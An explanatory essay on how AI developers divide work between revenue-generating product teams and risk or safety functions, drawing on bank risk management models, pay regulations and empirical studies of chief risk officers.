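# Risk functions and revenue units inside AI developers

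## Revenue units, risk functions and the decision to release a model

Companies that take large risks usually separate the people who earn money from the people who judge how much the company could lose. A revenue unit is the staff whose success the company measures by sales, users, profits or launches, such as a bank's trading desk or a software company's product team. A risk function is the staff who assess, limit or challenge the risks others take. Developers, meaning here the companies that train and release artificial intelligence (AI) models, face the same division of labour, because a new model can bring in revenue and also do harm that isn't counted in sales figures.

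A bank's trading desk that has made money all year on one kind of bond might want to double its holding. The risk manager objects that, with the larger holding, another fall in prices like the last bad one would cost more than the bank can comfortably absorb. The head of the desk replies that customers want the bonds and will buy them from a rival if this bank doesn't sell them. Neither can prove their case, because the loss may never happen. If the risk manager can veto the purchase, it stops unless someone more senior has the power to override the veto and uses it. If the risk manager can only advise, the desk may buy the bonds anyway, or the risk manager may take the disagreement to the executive above them both and eventually to the board of directors.

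### Why companies split the two jobs

It would be cheaper to let one good manager weigh profit against risk. *Why Risk Managers?* (Kishore, 2018) asks why banks do not simply pay their employees to pick the most valuable investment, and traces the problem to how pay works. The employee has to choose an investment and then work hard to make it succeed, but the bank cannot observe the hard work, so it can only reward results.

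In a hypothetical example, a bank employee chooses between two investments. The safe one has an 80% chance of returning $10 million and a 20% chance of returning $20 million, for an average of $12 million. The risky one has a 35% chance of returning $20 million and otherwise returns nothing, for an average of $7 million. To motivate the employee, the bank offers a bonus for reaching $20 million. The employee now prefers the risky investment because it offers a 35% chance of the bonus instead of 20%, even though it is worth far less to the bank. A flat salary would remove this temptation, along with the incentive to chase late borrowers or look for the best price.

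Kishore's solution is to split the tasks between a trader and a risk manager. The trader does the work and keeps the bonus. The risk manager does no work on the investment once it is made, so they need no such bonus and can refuse the bad choice. In Kishore's model, this produces both the right investment and the right amount of work. But the model assumes that the risk manager sees the same information as the trader and that choosing well takes no effort. Real risk managers often depend on the trading desk for their information, and finding out what a new AI model can do takes a lot of work.

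Landier, Sraer and Thesmar add in *Financial Risk Management* that a risk manager can be useful without refusing anything. In their model, a trader picks an asset and a risk manager approves or rejects it. The trader expects that the risk manager, who gains nothing special from a needlessly risky asset, is unlikely to approve one, and so more often proposes the sensible asset.

Kishore reviews two further reasons from older economic theory. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that an employer does better to put easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks in separate jobs, because a worker with both will focus on what the employer can measure. Avoided losses are harder to measure than sales. Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued in 1999 for separating tasks that conflict directly, such as looking for evidence of a person's guilt and looking for evidence of their innocence.

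Even an employee on a flat salary might judge badly. Marketplace (2011), an American business news outlet, noted that closeness to a deal can distort judgement. For example, a trader may come to believe that their own skill will make a particular strategy profitable. A second person who did not build the strategy is less attached to it.

Revenue units and risk functions can both misjudge a decision. Revenue units know what customers want and will pay, and their income covers everyone's salary, but they are less good at seeing losses that the revenue figures hide. Landier and his co-authors give the example of traders who, before the financial crisis of 2007–2008, were in effect selling insurance against rare events. The premiums came in steadily and looked like profit, while the payouts would come rarely and all at once. The risk function's job was to keep the bank from counting the whole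 premium as income and to make sure it set aside enough capital. But risk functions are biased too. In Kishore's model, a risk manager who dislikes uncertainty recommends the safe investment too often, which also loses the bank value.

### The three lines model

The most common plan for dividing these duties is the three lines model, also known as the three lines of defence. Its origins are obscure, according to *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2023). The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, suggested something similar in 1999, and the model spread widely after the financial crisis. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed it.

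In a bank, the first line is the business itself, such as the trading desk or the lending department. The Basel Committee's *Basel Consolidated Guidelines* (2026) make these units responsible for the risks they take. The desk in the example must therefore work out for itself how much its bonds could lose, report the figure and stay within its limits.

The second line consists of risk management and compliance, which monitors whether the bank obeys laws and its own policies. Risk managers measure exposures across the whole bank, so they can notice that three desks hold the same bond when each desk sees only its own holding. They also watch for breaches of limits, challenge decisions and report to senior management and the board. Their leader is the chief risk officer (CRO), a senior executive who does not run a revenue unit. The Basel Committee wants the CRO to have direct access to the board.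 The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two.

The board sits above all three and sets the bank's risk appetite, which is the amount and kind of risk the company may take in pursuit of its plans. It does this in advance, and the CRO then translates the risk appetite into numerical limits. When the desk and the risk manager disagree over the bonds, they can therefore check whether the larger holding fits within the limit instead of arguing from scratch about how much risk the bank should take. If the bank decides to exceed the limit for a time, the risk function should report the exception to the board.

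American supervisors draw the boundary between the lines in more detail. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks, defines a "front line unit" in its guidelines for large banks (OCC, 2023). The definition covers units that are accountable for a risk and generate revenue or cut expenses, as well as units that provide operational support or technology services, so the first line includes more than the revenue units. No front line executive may oversee a risk management unit. Risk managers should tell the chief executive and the board when they disagree with a front line unit about a material risk, and should tell the board when they disagree with the chief executive about one. The guidelines apply to banks with at least $50 billion in assets and some smaller ones. In December 2025 the regulator proposed raising that threshold to $700 billion, which would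 leave only the largest banks covered (OCC, 2025).

Outside banking, the three lines model is looser. The Institute of Internal Auditors revised it in 2020 and dropped "of defense" from the name, partly to stress that managing risk should help a company reach its goals as well as protect it. IIA (2020) treats the lines as roles rather than organisational units, so one team, or even one person, may hold both first and second line roles. It also concedes that the second line is never fully independent of management, whoever it reports to, because its advice and challenge are part of how management decides. A bank supervisor would accept much less overlap between the lines. An AI developer that says it follows "the three lines" could mean either version, and a risk manager's standing is very different under each.

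Critics cited by Schuett say that companies using the three lines model reward the first line for profit over caution, that the second line often lacks the expertise to challenge the first, and that people in each layer may assume another layer has done the checking. Risk managers may also fail to notice that they see only what the business chooses to show them, a problem that Kishore's model assumes does not arise. Schuett found no high-quality study that tests whether the three lines model reduces risk. Its popularity is weak evidence that it does. Scandals at companies that used it are also only weak evidence against it, since those companies may have applied it badly.

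### The three lines in an AI developer

Schuett's proposal places research and product development in the first line. Responsibility for a model's risks starts with the managers who lead individual products or research projects and rises to the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer. These teams estimate how likely and how severe a harm would be, train the model to behave better, protect it from theft and restrict who may use it. Their estimates rest largely on evaluations, which test what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. For example, an evaluation might test whether a model can help a novice break into a computer network, or whether it still refuses when the novice disguises the request.

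The second line would be a risk management team under a chief risk officer, together with the legal and compliance team. They would supply expertise that researchers lack, draft policies and challenge the first line's conclusions. Schuett observed in 2023 that the big technology companies already had risk teams, but that these looked mainly at dangers to the business, such as lawsuits, and seldom at harm to society. Smaller laboratories usually had no such team, though OpenAI's new Preparedness team was an exception. Internal audit would form the third line, perhaps with help from an independent ethics board.

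Many developers publish a safety framework, which fits awkwardly into this plan. The framework is a set of rules that links a model's measured capabilities to required safeguards and decisions. A typical rule sets a capability threshold, a level of some dangerous ability at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards or halt. The framework serves some of the same purposes as a bank's statement of risk appetite. Schuett lists such policies among the tools of the first line, which would write them with the second line's support. In a large American bank, by contrast, independent risk managers design the risk framework and the board or its risk committee approves it. Who drafts the rules matters because the drafter chooses the thresholds and which tests count.

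Safety researchers are the hardest people to classify as first or second line. Suppose a researcher spends four months training a model to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, then tests whether the refusals hold up well enough for release. The training is first line work because it helps make the product, but judging whether the refusals are good enough is second line work. The researcher may understand the safeguard better than anyone else in the company, and also has the most reason to hope it works. Banks face a milder form of this problem. The Basel Committee allows their staff to rotate between business and risk jobs, but says risk managers should not oversee activities they used to run. A developer that applied this rule strictly would need a second group of experts able to test the safeguard, and such people are scarce.

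Schuett suggests keeping second line duties away from technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams where possible, because these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. But at many developers these are the teams that assess risks and raise objections, so "risk function" here covers any safety, preparedness, security, policy or compliance team that does this work, regardless of its place on the organization chart.

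Lawyers are easier to classify, at least in theory. In Schuett's scheme, a legal team belongs to the first line if it is responsible for compliance and to the second if it only writes opinions. Security staff present the same difficulty as researchers, because they build the defences around a model and then report on whether those defences are good enough.

### From training to release

AI developers take months to decide whether to release a model, whereas a bank can refuse a trade in an afternoon. Developers make much of that decision before anyone calls a meeting about release.

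The developer first trains the model on a very large body of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and to decline some of them. By this time the company has spent heavily on computing, and the product team may already have planned a launch. Staff can evaluate unfinished versions of the model to get early warning of problems, but the results may not hold for the final version because later training can change its abilities and behaviour.

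Next, testers evaluate the finished or nearly finished model. The risk function, or the researchers acting as one, compares the results with the thresholds in the safety framework. If the result is clear, the discussion is short. Often it is unclear, because the model fails a dangerous task in most attempts but succeeds in a few, or because the testers suspect that a better prompt would have elicited more capability. Another two weeks of testing might resolve the uncertainty, but the launch may be ten days away.

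Internal deployment, a developer's own use of a model, often starts before any outsider has access. The developer has a commercial interest in the model even before there are paying customers, because its engineers want the better tool to speed up their work, including work on the next product. Some of the risks are also already present, since a model with access to the company's code and computers can do damage there without being released to the public.

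Release means making the model available outside the developer, and it can happen in stages. The developer may first give access to a few testers or selected customers, then to the public through an app or an interface that lets other companies build on the model. In both cases the model stays on computers the developer controls or rents, so staff can watch for misuse and withdraw access. A developer may instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, for anyone to download, but it cannot then recall the copies.

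The two sides can bargain over these degrees. In the bond example, they might settle on a smaller purchase. A developer can likewise narrow a release by admitting fewer users, switching off a feature or adding a filter, and it can also delay or cancel the model. The Basel Committee says that a bank without adequate risk management for a new financial product should by default delay the product until that risk management is in place. Such a rule hurts the revenue unit first, because it has promised customers a date.

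After launch, the developer continues to retrain the model, connect it to new tools, loosen filters that block too many harmless requests, or offer it to new groups of customers. Each change may be small enough to escape a full review, but a model that could only write text presents a different risk once it can also send email and spend money. The Basel Committee asks banks to review expanded products as well as new ones, and to compare the risks that appear with those they first projected. Someone at a developer with frequent updates has to decide which changes are large enough to need new evaluations, and the product team that wants a change is usually the first to know about it.

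## How pay and careers set the two sides against each other

A risk manager with no stake in a deal may still fail to deter a bad one, because the revenue unit's rewards can grow so large that its staff will propose the deal even when they expect a refusal. Landier and colleagues used their 2009 model of a trader and a risk manager to work out when this happens.

### When a risk manager changes the trader's choice

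In the model, the market is equally likely to turn out to be in state 1 or state 2, and the trader picks one of two assets. Asset 1 earns R1 in state 1 and loses L1 in state 2. Asset 2 earns R2 in state 2 and loses L2 in state 1. The assets have the same average payoff, since R1 − L1 equals R2 − L2, but asset 1 is riskier because its possible gain and loss are both larger.

Before the trader chooses an asset, both people see a signal about which state is coming, such as a research forecast. The signal is right with probability μ > 1/2. The bank does best if the trader follows the signal, picking asset 2 when it points to state 2.

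The trader's reward is g, which combines their bonus contract with their attitude to risk. The trader does not share in losses, so g is zero when the asset fails. When the asset succeeds, the reward from the riskier asset, g(R1), is larger than the reward from the safer one, g(R2), so the trader leans towards the riskier asset before seeing any signal.

The risk manager's reward, h, is also zero after a loss. Approval has a cost, c, because the bank can't use the same capital for another trade. The risk manager learns c only after the trader has chosen, and approves if the expected reward is greater than c. When choosing, the trader knows only F(x), the probability that c is below x.

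Suppose the signal points to state 2. Asset 2 then succeeds with probability μ, so the risk manager's expected reward from it is μh(R2) and the chance of approval is F(μh(R2)). Asset 1 succeeds with probability 1 − μ, and its chance of approval is F((1 − μ)h(R1)). The trader follows the signal if

μ × F(μh(R2)) × g(R2) > (1 − μ) × F((1 − μ)h(R1)) × g(R1)

This is condition (2) in the paper. Each side is the product of the asset's chance of success, its chance of approval and the trader's reward for success. Asset 2, on the left, has the better odds and the smaller reward. If the right-hand side, for asset 1, is larger, the trader proposes asset 1 whatever the signal. The risk manager can still refuse it, but then the bank invests in nothing and misses the profit it could have expected from asset 2.

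An example with invented figures illustrates the condition. The signal is right 70% of the time and points to asset 2. The trader earns $100,000 if asset 2 succeeds and $400,000 if asset 1 succeeds. A success with either asset is worth $100,000 to the risk manager, and c is equally likely to be any amount between zero and $100,000.

The risk manager expects $70,000 from asset 2, so there is a 70% chance that c is low enough for approval. The trader's expected reward is therefore 70% of 70% of $100,000, or $49,000. Asset 1 has a 30% chance of success and a 30% chance of approval, so the trader's expected reward is only $36,000, and the trader picks asset 2. If nobody could refuse the trade, the trader would expect $70,000 from asset 2 and $120,000 from asset 1, and would pick asset 1.

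With a uniform cost of capital like this one, and a risk manager who earns the same from either success, the condition simplifies to g(R1)/g(R2) < (μ/(1 − μ))². The left side is the trader's earnings from the risky asset as a multiple of earnings from the other asset. The right side is squared because the signal affects both the asset's chance of success and its chance of approval. The table shows the earnings ratio above which the trader ignores the signal in this illustrative case.

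| | Signal right 70% of the time | Signal right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| No risk manager | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Risk manager earns the same from either asset | 5.4 | 2.25 |
| Risk manager earns twice as much from the risky asset | 2.7 | 1.1 |

The trader in the example has a ratio of 4, which is below the limit of 5.4, so oversight works. It fails if the signal is right only 60% of the time, because the risk manager then has less reason to prefer one asset to the other. It also fails if the risk manager earns twice as much from the risky asset. The chance that asset 1 is approved then doubles to 60%, and the trader's expected reward from proposing it rises from $36,000 to $72,000.

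The risk manager's flat reward in this model differs from a fixed salary because it is paid only if the approved asset succeeds. The amount is the same for either asset. If the reward for approving an asset did not depend on whether it succeeded, the risk manager would approve both assets equally often and the limit would fall back to 2.3, as if nobody were checking. The risk manager is useful because they care about failure and have little to gain from an unusually large success.

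More risk can weaken oversight even when pay contracts stay the same. If R1 and L1 rise by the same amount, asset 1 is worth no more to the bank on average, but the trader collects a share of the larger gain and none of the larger loss, so the trader's ratio rises, perhaps past the limit. Landier and colleagues note that greater optimism about the risky asset has the same effect as a bigger bonus. An engineer who is sure that a model is safe may therefore push for its release as hard as one whose bonus depends on the release.

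A bank can discourage trades that go against the evidence by charging more for the capital they use. In the model, a large enough surcharge always makes the trader choose the right asset. The surcharge works less well if the evidence is poor or if the bank bases it on market prices that understate the risk. The Swiss bank UBS, which lost billions on American mortgages in the financial crisis, had passed its cheap funding on to its business units without adjusting the price for how they used it.

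These results come from a simple model, and the evidence for them from real banks is anecdotal. Landier and colleagues quote an executive at a troubled bank who recalled, "As long as you could grow revenues, you could keep your bonus growing." The quote is consistent with the model, but also with many other explanations of the crisis.

### A job on the trading desk

The trader may also be able to offer the risk manager something, not necessarily money, in return for approval. Landier and colleagues suggest a lucrative career opportunity in the front office, where the traders work, in exchange for lax supervision.

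Suppose the trader in the illustrative example can promise help with such a job, which costs the trader $45,000 in effort and favours and is worth the same to the risk manager. The risk manager now gains $75,000 on average from approving asset 1, with $30,000 from the asset and $45,000 from the promise. This raises the chance of approval from 30% to 75%. After the cost of the favour, the trader can expect $56,250 from asset 1, more than the $49,000 from asset 2. Oversight has failed even though the risk manager's official pay hasn't changed.

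The paper's general result is that side payments can make oversight fail where it would otherwise work. This happens in more cases as the gap between g(R1) and h(R1) widens, because a trader with more to gain can offer the risk manager a larger side payment. If a bank cuts the risk manager's share of the upside to make them more independent, they become less eager to approve a risky asset, but the gap that makes a side payment worthwhile also widens.

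Landier and colleagues point to Jérôme Kerviel, whose unauthorised bets cost the French bank Société Générale about €5 billion in 2008. Kerviel had moved to trading from the back office, which processes and checks trades, and the bank's inquiry mentioned collusion by a member of its support staff. The case shows that back-office staff could become traders, but not that anyone offered a promotion in return for silence. Even without such an offer, a risk manager who hopes to join the trading desk next year has a reason not to annoy the people who will do the hiring. The Basel Committee addresses moves in the opposite direction with its rule that risk managers should not oversee activities they used to run.

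### Rules for the pay of control staff

After the crisis, financial authorities tried to protect risk managers by regulating how banks pay them. In *FSF Principles for Sound Compensation Practices* (2009), the Financial Stability Forum, an international body that soon became the Financial Stability Board, concluded that most banks had treated pay as separate from risk management, and that bonuses could be powerful enough to defeat risk controls.

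The third principle concerns control staff, meaning people in risk management, compliance and similar jobs. Their pay should be independent of the business areas they oversee and should match the importance of their role. Front-line staff should have no influence over it. The Financial Stability Forum warned that control staff lose their independence if their pay depends heavily on short-term results. It also warned against paying them too little, since a bank would then struggle to hire capable people and their authority might suffer. (Researchers have even used the CRO's pay relative to other executives' as a measure of the risk function's rank.)

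Risk managers also need protection because they affect other people's bonuses. Two traders may earn the same profit while one takes far more risk, and the bank needs a risk manager to estimate the difference before it sets their bonuses. A trader who could influence the risk manager's pay would have an indirect way to raise their own.

In Britain, the principle binds banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises them, sets the rules in the *Control Functions* chapter of its rulebook. Control staff must have appropriate authority and be independent of the business units they oversee, and their pay must be high enough to attract qualified people. A bank must base that pay on the objectives of their own function, regardless of how the business areas they control perform. The board's pay committee must directly oversee the pay of senior risk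 and compliance officers. Britain took the wording from *Title VII Prudential Supervision* of the European Union's banking directive, which contains the same requirements.

The rule allows bonuses for risk managers, provided the bank can find something suitable to reward. This makes sense under the model, in which a risk manager who is indifferent to failure is no use. But finding a suitable measure is difficult because nobody can count the losses that a refusal prevented. Rewarding the number of refusals will produce too many of them, and rewarding prompt approvals gives risk managers the same goal as the traders.

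In its guidance, the PRA says bonuses should usually be smaller relative to salary for control staff than for staff in the business units they control. It also says a bank should consider cutting the bonuses of senior control staff when weaknesses in their own function contributed to a failure. When control staff have concerns about an employee's behaviour or risk-taking, they should have significant input into that employee's award. The PRA thinks undue influence is a particular danger when control staff work inside another business area. That area's managers may comment on the person's performance but should not decide the pay.

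British regulators have recently loosened other parts of the pay regime. The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025), a joint policy statement with the Financial Conduct Authority, cut the minimum period over which banks must spread the deferred part of senior managers' bonuses from up to seven years to four. Its amendments do not change the chapter on control staff. In the European Union, the European Banking Authority's *Guidelines on sound remuneration policies under CRD* still apply.

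These rules also cover the CRO, because British regulators class CROs as "material risk takers", as the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* explains. In larger banks, at least half of a material risk taker's bonus must normally be in shares or similar instruments, and the bank must be able to reclaim a bonus for at least seven years. Staff whose pay and bonuses are low enough are exempt from some of these requirements. A bank CRO therefore often has a financial stake in the bank's success, but must wait to receive much of it and may have to give it back.

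The PRA found that banks discovered about 70% of the bad outcomes of decisions within four years, but less than half within three. A three-year deferral would have released many bonuses too early, and even the wider pay regime's four-year minimum misses about 30% of cases. The power to reclaim bonuses covers some of these, if the bank uses it.

Banks have been reluctant to penalise senior managers. The PRA found that in 80% of the incidents that led banks to cut some employees' deferred bonuses, no senior manager lost any pay, according to *UK regulatory reform emphasising individual accountability through remuneration*, a briefing by the law firm A&O Shearman. The 2025 amendments require banks to set criteria for adjusting the pay of people whose role or seniority makes them responsible.

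These figures mostly concern deferral and punishment. They don't measure whether risk managers with protected pay refuse more bad trades than those without it, which is the intended effect of the rule on control staff. The case for that rule rests more on reasoning like that in the model, and on the experience of the crisis, than on a direct test.

### Equity in an AI developer

The bank pay rules don't apply to AI developers, which often pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or similar claims on the company's value. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered employees the chance to sell some of their equity to investors while the company was still private. Safety researchers can own the same kind of equity as product managers, so both gain if a new model raises the company's value.

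Developers usually keep the size of individual awards, bonus formulas and promotion criteria private, so outsiders can seldom tell whether a safety researcher's performance rating depends on releasing a model on time, or whether a product manager contributes to that rating. These details matter as much as the equity itself, because a safety researcher with a large shareholding may still object freely if nobody punishes them for it, and one with no shares may keep quiet to protect their chances of promotion.

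Equity has an advantage over the trader's bonus, because shares lose value when things go badly. Suppose a safety researcher owns shares worth $1 million. A launch will add 20% to the company's value if it goes well, but there is a 2% chance of an accident that halves the value instead. On average, the researcher gains $186,000 from the launch. That figure includes the damage to the company, but it includes harm to others only if the company pays for it. If the accident injured thousands of people and the company's lawyers limited the damages, the share price might recover while victims were still living with their injuries.

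A delay costs this researcher less than a cancellation. If two more months of testing only postpone the gain, the shares should end up worth about as much as they would have been without the delay. But an employee who plans to sell shares in March has a personal reason to want the launch in February, even if the company would lose little by waiting until May. A stock market listing can create similar pressure around the date when staff may first sell, though afterwards they have more chances to sell, so any single date matters less.

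Selling shares early also lets the researcher keep the money if a serious flaw appears a year later, unless the company has a right to take it back, and the new shareholders bear the loss. Bank regulators require long deferrals of pay to prevent this. Nobody yet knows how long the deferral should be for AI, because developers have only a few years of experience with the harms of powerful models.

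A risk manager at a large bank can refuse one desk's trade without much effect on the bank's share price. But at a developer that earns most of its revenue from one family of models, a safety team that delays the next model may reduce the value of its own shares. Such a developer would find it hard to meet the British requirement to separate control staff's pay from the business areas they oversee if it paid those staff in ordinary shares, because the business area is most of the company.

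A developer could pay safety staff more in salary and less in equity, or make them wait longer to sell their equity, but either change might make the job less attractive. The Financial Stability Forum's warning about low pay applies here, because a researcher who can test a frontier model could often earn a great deal by building one. Removing equity without replacing its value would leave the safety team short of the people it needs.

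### Mission, reputation and the next job

People work on AI safety for reasons besides money. Someone who took the job to prevent a catastrophe may object to a launch that would make them rich, and may find it easier to object once they have enough money. Concern for their reputation can also give them a reason to object. Safety researchers often publish their work and know colleagues at other organisations, so a researcher who approves a model that later causes serious harm could lose the respect of people whose opinion they value.

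Researchers' incentives depend partly on the job they want next. A researcher who hopes to work for a regulator, a university or an independent testing organisation benefits from a record of careful judgement. One who wants to lead a product team at the same company needs that team's goodwill. This goodwill acts as the side payment in the trader model, but without an explicit bargain. Financial ties can also continue after an employee leaves. OpenAI's exit agreements once put former employees' equity at risk if they criticised the company.

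A sense of mission can also favour release. Employees who believe their company is more careful than its rivals may think the world is safer if the company stays ahead, and that it needs revenue from new models to do so. They can then argue for a launch on safety grounds. This is reasonable if the belief is true, but an employee who owns shares also has a financial motive for believing it, and may not know how much the shares affect their judgement.

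### When safeguards compete with the product

Product staff can put off safety work even when no bonus rewards them for doing so. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people building AI agents at IBM. These agents use software tools and carry out several steps of a task with little supervision. The interviewees came from different product teams, working on uses such as customer support and information technology. In interviews of about an hour, they ranked five risks relevant to their product, explained the order, and described how they had tried to control one of them.

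The most common complaint, made by 22 of the 35 interviewees, was that safeguards increased engineering work, partly because someone had to maintain them after launch. Twelve described a trade-off with the agent's performance, since restricting its tools or data could make it less useful. Ten said that safety work competed with business priorities, and nine said they put it off because of time pressure. One interviewee said the team had limited engineering capacity and built other features first. Another gave low priority to the risk that the agent would exploit its users' trust, because the product plan left that problem for much later.

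Responsibility was also unclear, so a weakness could remain even if nobody wanted an unsafe product. Fifteen people described limited ownership of risks that came from other teams' components or fell outside what they saw as their job. One team relied on a tool with a security weakness, but the team that had built the tool did not prioritize fixing it, so the first team had to look for a workaround.

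The counts show how many people raised a point in conversation, not what percentage of staff agree with it. The participants all worked at one company and had experience of dealing with risks in agents, which probably made them more alert to danger than the average product builder. IBM also had an AI ethics board and software for managing AI risks, but Lee and colleagues did not directly assess how well these covered agents. The study also does not isolate the effect of pay. A person who postpones a safeguard may be protecting a bonus, or may simply have too much other work.

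The interviewees gave more attention to risks that threatened the product. Fourteen cared about whether a problem would make the agent perform its task badly, and thirteen about whether it would put users off. Eleven considered the legal or financial consequences of breaking a regulation. One interviewee gave high priority to leaks of personal data to outside tools because clients were always worried about them.

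## Where the risk function sits: independent or merged with development

A risk manager's boss decides their pay, projects and staffing, and whether to escalate their objections. A company can give that power to the head of a separate risk unit with its own reporting line to the board. Or it can put risk staff inside the teams whose work they judge, under the same executive as the people who build the product.

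Suppose two AI developers each employ a biological weapons specialist to judge whether a new model is safe to release. At the first developer, the specialist works in a unit separate from the training team. Nobody on the training team can block their promotion, and the head of the unit can take a bad result to the board. But the specialist first sees the model three weeks before launch, with a summary from the training team, and doesn't know that an earlier version behaved strangely.

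At the second developer, the specialist works with the training team and learns in the first month that the training data include a large collection of virology papers. Removing them at that point takes an afternoon. By launch week, though, the specialist has spent half a year on the model, likes the people who built it, and reports to a manager who has promised to finish it on time.

Each arrangement makes a different assumption of the trader and risk manager model less likely to hold. A separate risk specialist may not see the same evidence as the development team, while one embedded in that team may come to want its work approved.

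### Strong risk functions and bank losses

The most detailed evidence on strong risk functions comes from American banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli asked whether banks with strong and independent risk functions suffered smaller extreme losses. They studied the 72 publicly listed companies among the 100 largest American bank holding companies (parent companies that own banks) at the end of 2007. These 72 companies held 78% of the American banking system's assets.

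Ellul and Yerramilli used the companies' annual filings to build a Risk Management Index for each year from 1994 to 2009. It has six components, four about the CRO and two about the board committee that oversees risk.

| Component | What it records | Average over all companies and years |
|---|---|---|
| CRO present | Whether anyone is responsible for risk across the whole company | 80.6% |
| CRO executive | Whether the CRO is an executive officer | 40.2% |
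| CRO top five | Whether the CRO is among the five highest-paid executives | 20.5% |
| CRO centrality | The CRO's pay without shares and options, as a share of the chief executive's total pay | 31.3% |
| Risk committee experience | Whether at least one independent director on the committee has worked in banking or finance | 30.7% |
| Active risk committee | Whether the committee met more often than the average that year | 43.9% |

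They combined the six measures with principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum capturing the most variation in the measures. Because the weights came from the data, the researchers did not have to decide whether a CRO's rank matters more than a director's experience.

Some of the pay figures are estimates, because listed companies have to disclose pay only for their five highest-paid executives. When the CRO was not one of them, Ellul and Yerramilli assumed that the CRO earned slightly less than the fifth. This probably overstates the pay of many junior CROs, which should make a link between the index and risk harder to find.

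Only 40% of the companies had a CRO in 1994, but all of them did by 2008, so having one did little to distinguish banks just before the crisis. Differences in the index came mostly from the CRO's rank and pay and from the board committee.

The main outcome was tail risk, the average fall in a company's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year (about a dozen). It averaged 4.7%. Share prices reflect investors' fears as well as actual losses, but they can be used to compare banks with very different businesses.

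Banks with a stronger risk function before the crisis did better during it. Ellul and Yerramilli averaged each bank's index of risk-function strength over 2005 and 2006 and compared it with results in 2007 and 2008, adjusting for size, capital and other features. An index one standard deviation higher, a typical gap between banks, went with 10.6% lower tail risk, a 41.6% higher annual stock return and an 89.2% higher return on assets. These banks also had a smaller proportion of bad loans. The return on assets figure is relative to the average for 2007 and 2008, when many banks earned little, so a modest gain in profit looks very large. Ellul and Yerramilli urged caution about the size of the crisis results.

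It is less clear how the stronger risk functions helped. They may have kept their banks away from the riskiest mortgage securities, those without backing from a government-sponsored agency, but the link between stronger risk functions and smaller holdings lost its statistical significance once Ellul and Yerramilli allowed for the very largest banks holding disproportionately many of these securities.

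Ellul and Yerramilli also studied the whole period from 1995 to 2010. A one-standard-deviation rise in the index was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk the next year in comparisons between banks, and 13.2% lower in comparisons within the same bank over time. These reductions would lower the average loss on the worst days from 4.7% to about 4.4% and 4.1%, respectively. Throughout the period, banks with a high index also had a higher return on assets. Their annual stock returns were higher only in the crisis, so shareholders apparently put no special value on a strong risk function in ordinary years.

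### Cautious banks and powerful risk managers

A cautious bank might appoint a powerful CRO and also avoid dangerous investments, so the CRO would get credit for caution that was already there. Ellul and Yerramilli call this the business model channel. A bank that plans to take more risk can also strengthen its risk function first. They call this the hedging channel, and it would hide some of the risk function's benefit. Banks with a high index did have larger derivatives operations and thinner capital, and without adjustments for such differences, the link between the index and tail risk was not statistically significant.

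Banks' behaviour after Russia's 1998 financial crisis helps distinguish the two channels. Banks with high tail risk in 1998 scored lower on the index than other banks from 1999 to 2009, and their scores rose no faster. If banks chose their risk functions to suit their risks, those that suffered most in 1998 should have strengthened theirs most afterwards. The results instead support the business model channel, in which a bank's culture changes slowly and shapes both its risks and the standing of its risk managers.

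Comparing each bank with itself removes the effect of a culture that stays the same, but a bank's attitude to risk may change. After a frightening year, a board might sell risky assets and promote the CRO in the same month, and the promotion would seem to have reduced the risk. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further tests for this, including one using instrumental variables, which tries to isolate changes in the index that did not come from a change in attitude. They concluded that changes in attitude could not explain the whole result, but they thought that attitude and the strength of the risk function both mattered in practice and that their effects were very hard to separate.

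The study is therefore decent evidence that powerful risk managers reduce extreme losses somewhat, though an unknown part of the effect is due to the kind of bank that appoints them. It is much weaker evidence for keeping risk staff apart from the business, because none of the six components measures where the risk managers work, who appoints them or whether the CRO answers to the chief executive. A bank could score highly with most of its risk staff on the trading floor, as long as their leader was senior and well paid and the board's committee met often.

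### Who the CRO answers to

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) examines how the chief risk officer's (CRO's) reporting line related to banks' stock returns and return on equity during 2007 and 2008. Banks whose CRO reported straight to the board did significantly better than those whose CRO reported to the chief executive or someone else. More familiar signs of good governance, such as a board with many independent directors, mostly had no link with performance, or a negative one.

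The result is plausible because a chief executive who wants growth can soften a warning before the board hears it, or make life difficult for the person who gave it, and reporting directly to the board makes both harder. But the study shares the weakness of Ellul and Yerramilli's. A board that insists on hearing from the CRO in person is probably attentive in other ways, which may be why its bank was safer. Both studies also measure losses to the bank and its shareholders, and a risk function could be good at preventing those while largely overlooking harm to other people.

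Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, had no permanent chief risk officer (CRO) for most of 2022, while the danger to the bank grew. It had put a large part of its customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose that year. It failed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of its own supervision of the bank found that the CRO had left the role in April 2022 and that no permanent successor took over until January 2023.

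The vacancy did not cause the original mistake, because the bank bought most of the bonds while it still had a CRO. According to the Federal Reserve, the bank had breached its own limits on interest rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it responded to a breach by changing its assumptions about how long customers would leave their deposits in place, which lowered the measured risk without changing the bonds. A strong CRO might have rejected the new assumptions. But the earlier CRO had not kept the bank within its limits, so filling the post faster may not have been enough.

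### Influence from working close to the business

Field research has found that risk managers' influence depends only partly on their rank. Anette Mikes's *From counting risk to making risk count* (2011), based on case studies of two banks and 53 interviews at five others, found that some risk functions focused on measurement, while others distrusted the numbers and instead gave senior managers scenarios and expert opinions about emerging risks. Giving that kind of advice is hard without close contact with the business, because risk managers need to know what it is planning before the plans appear in any figures.

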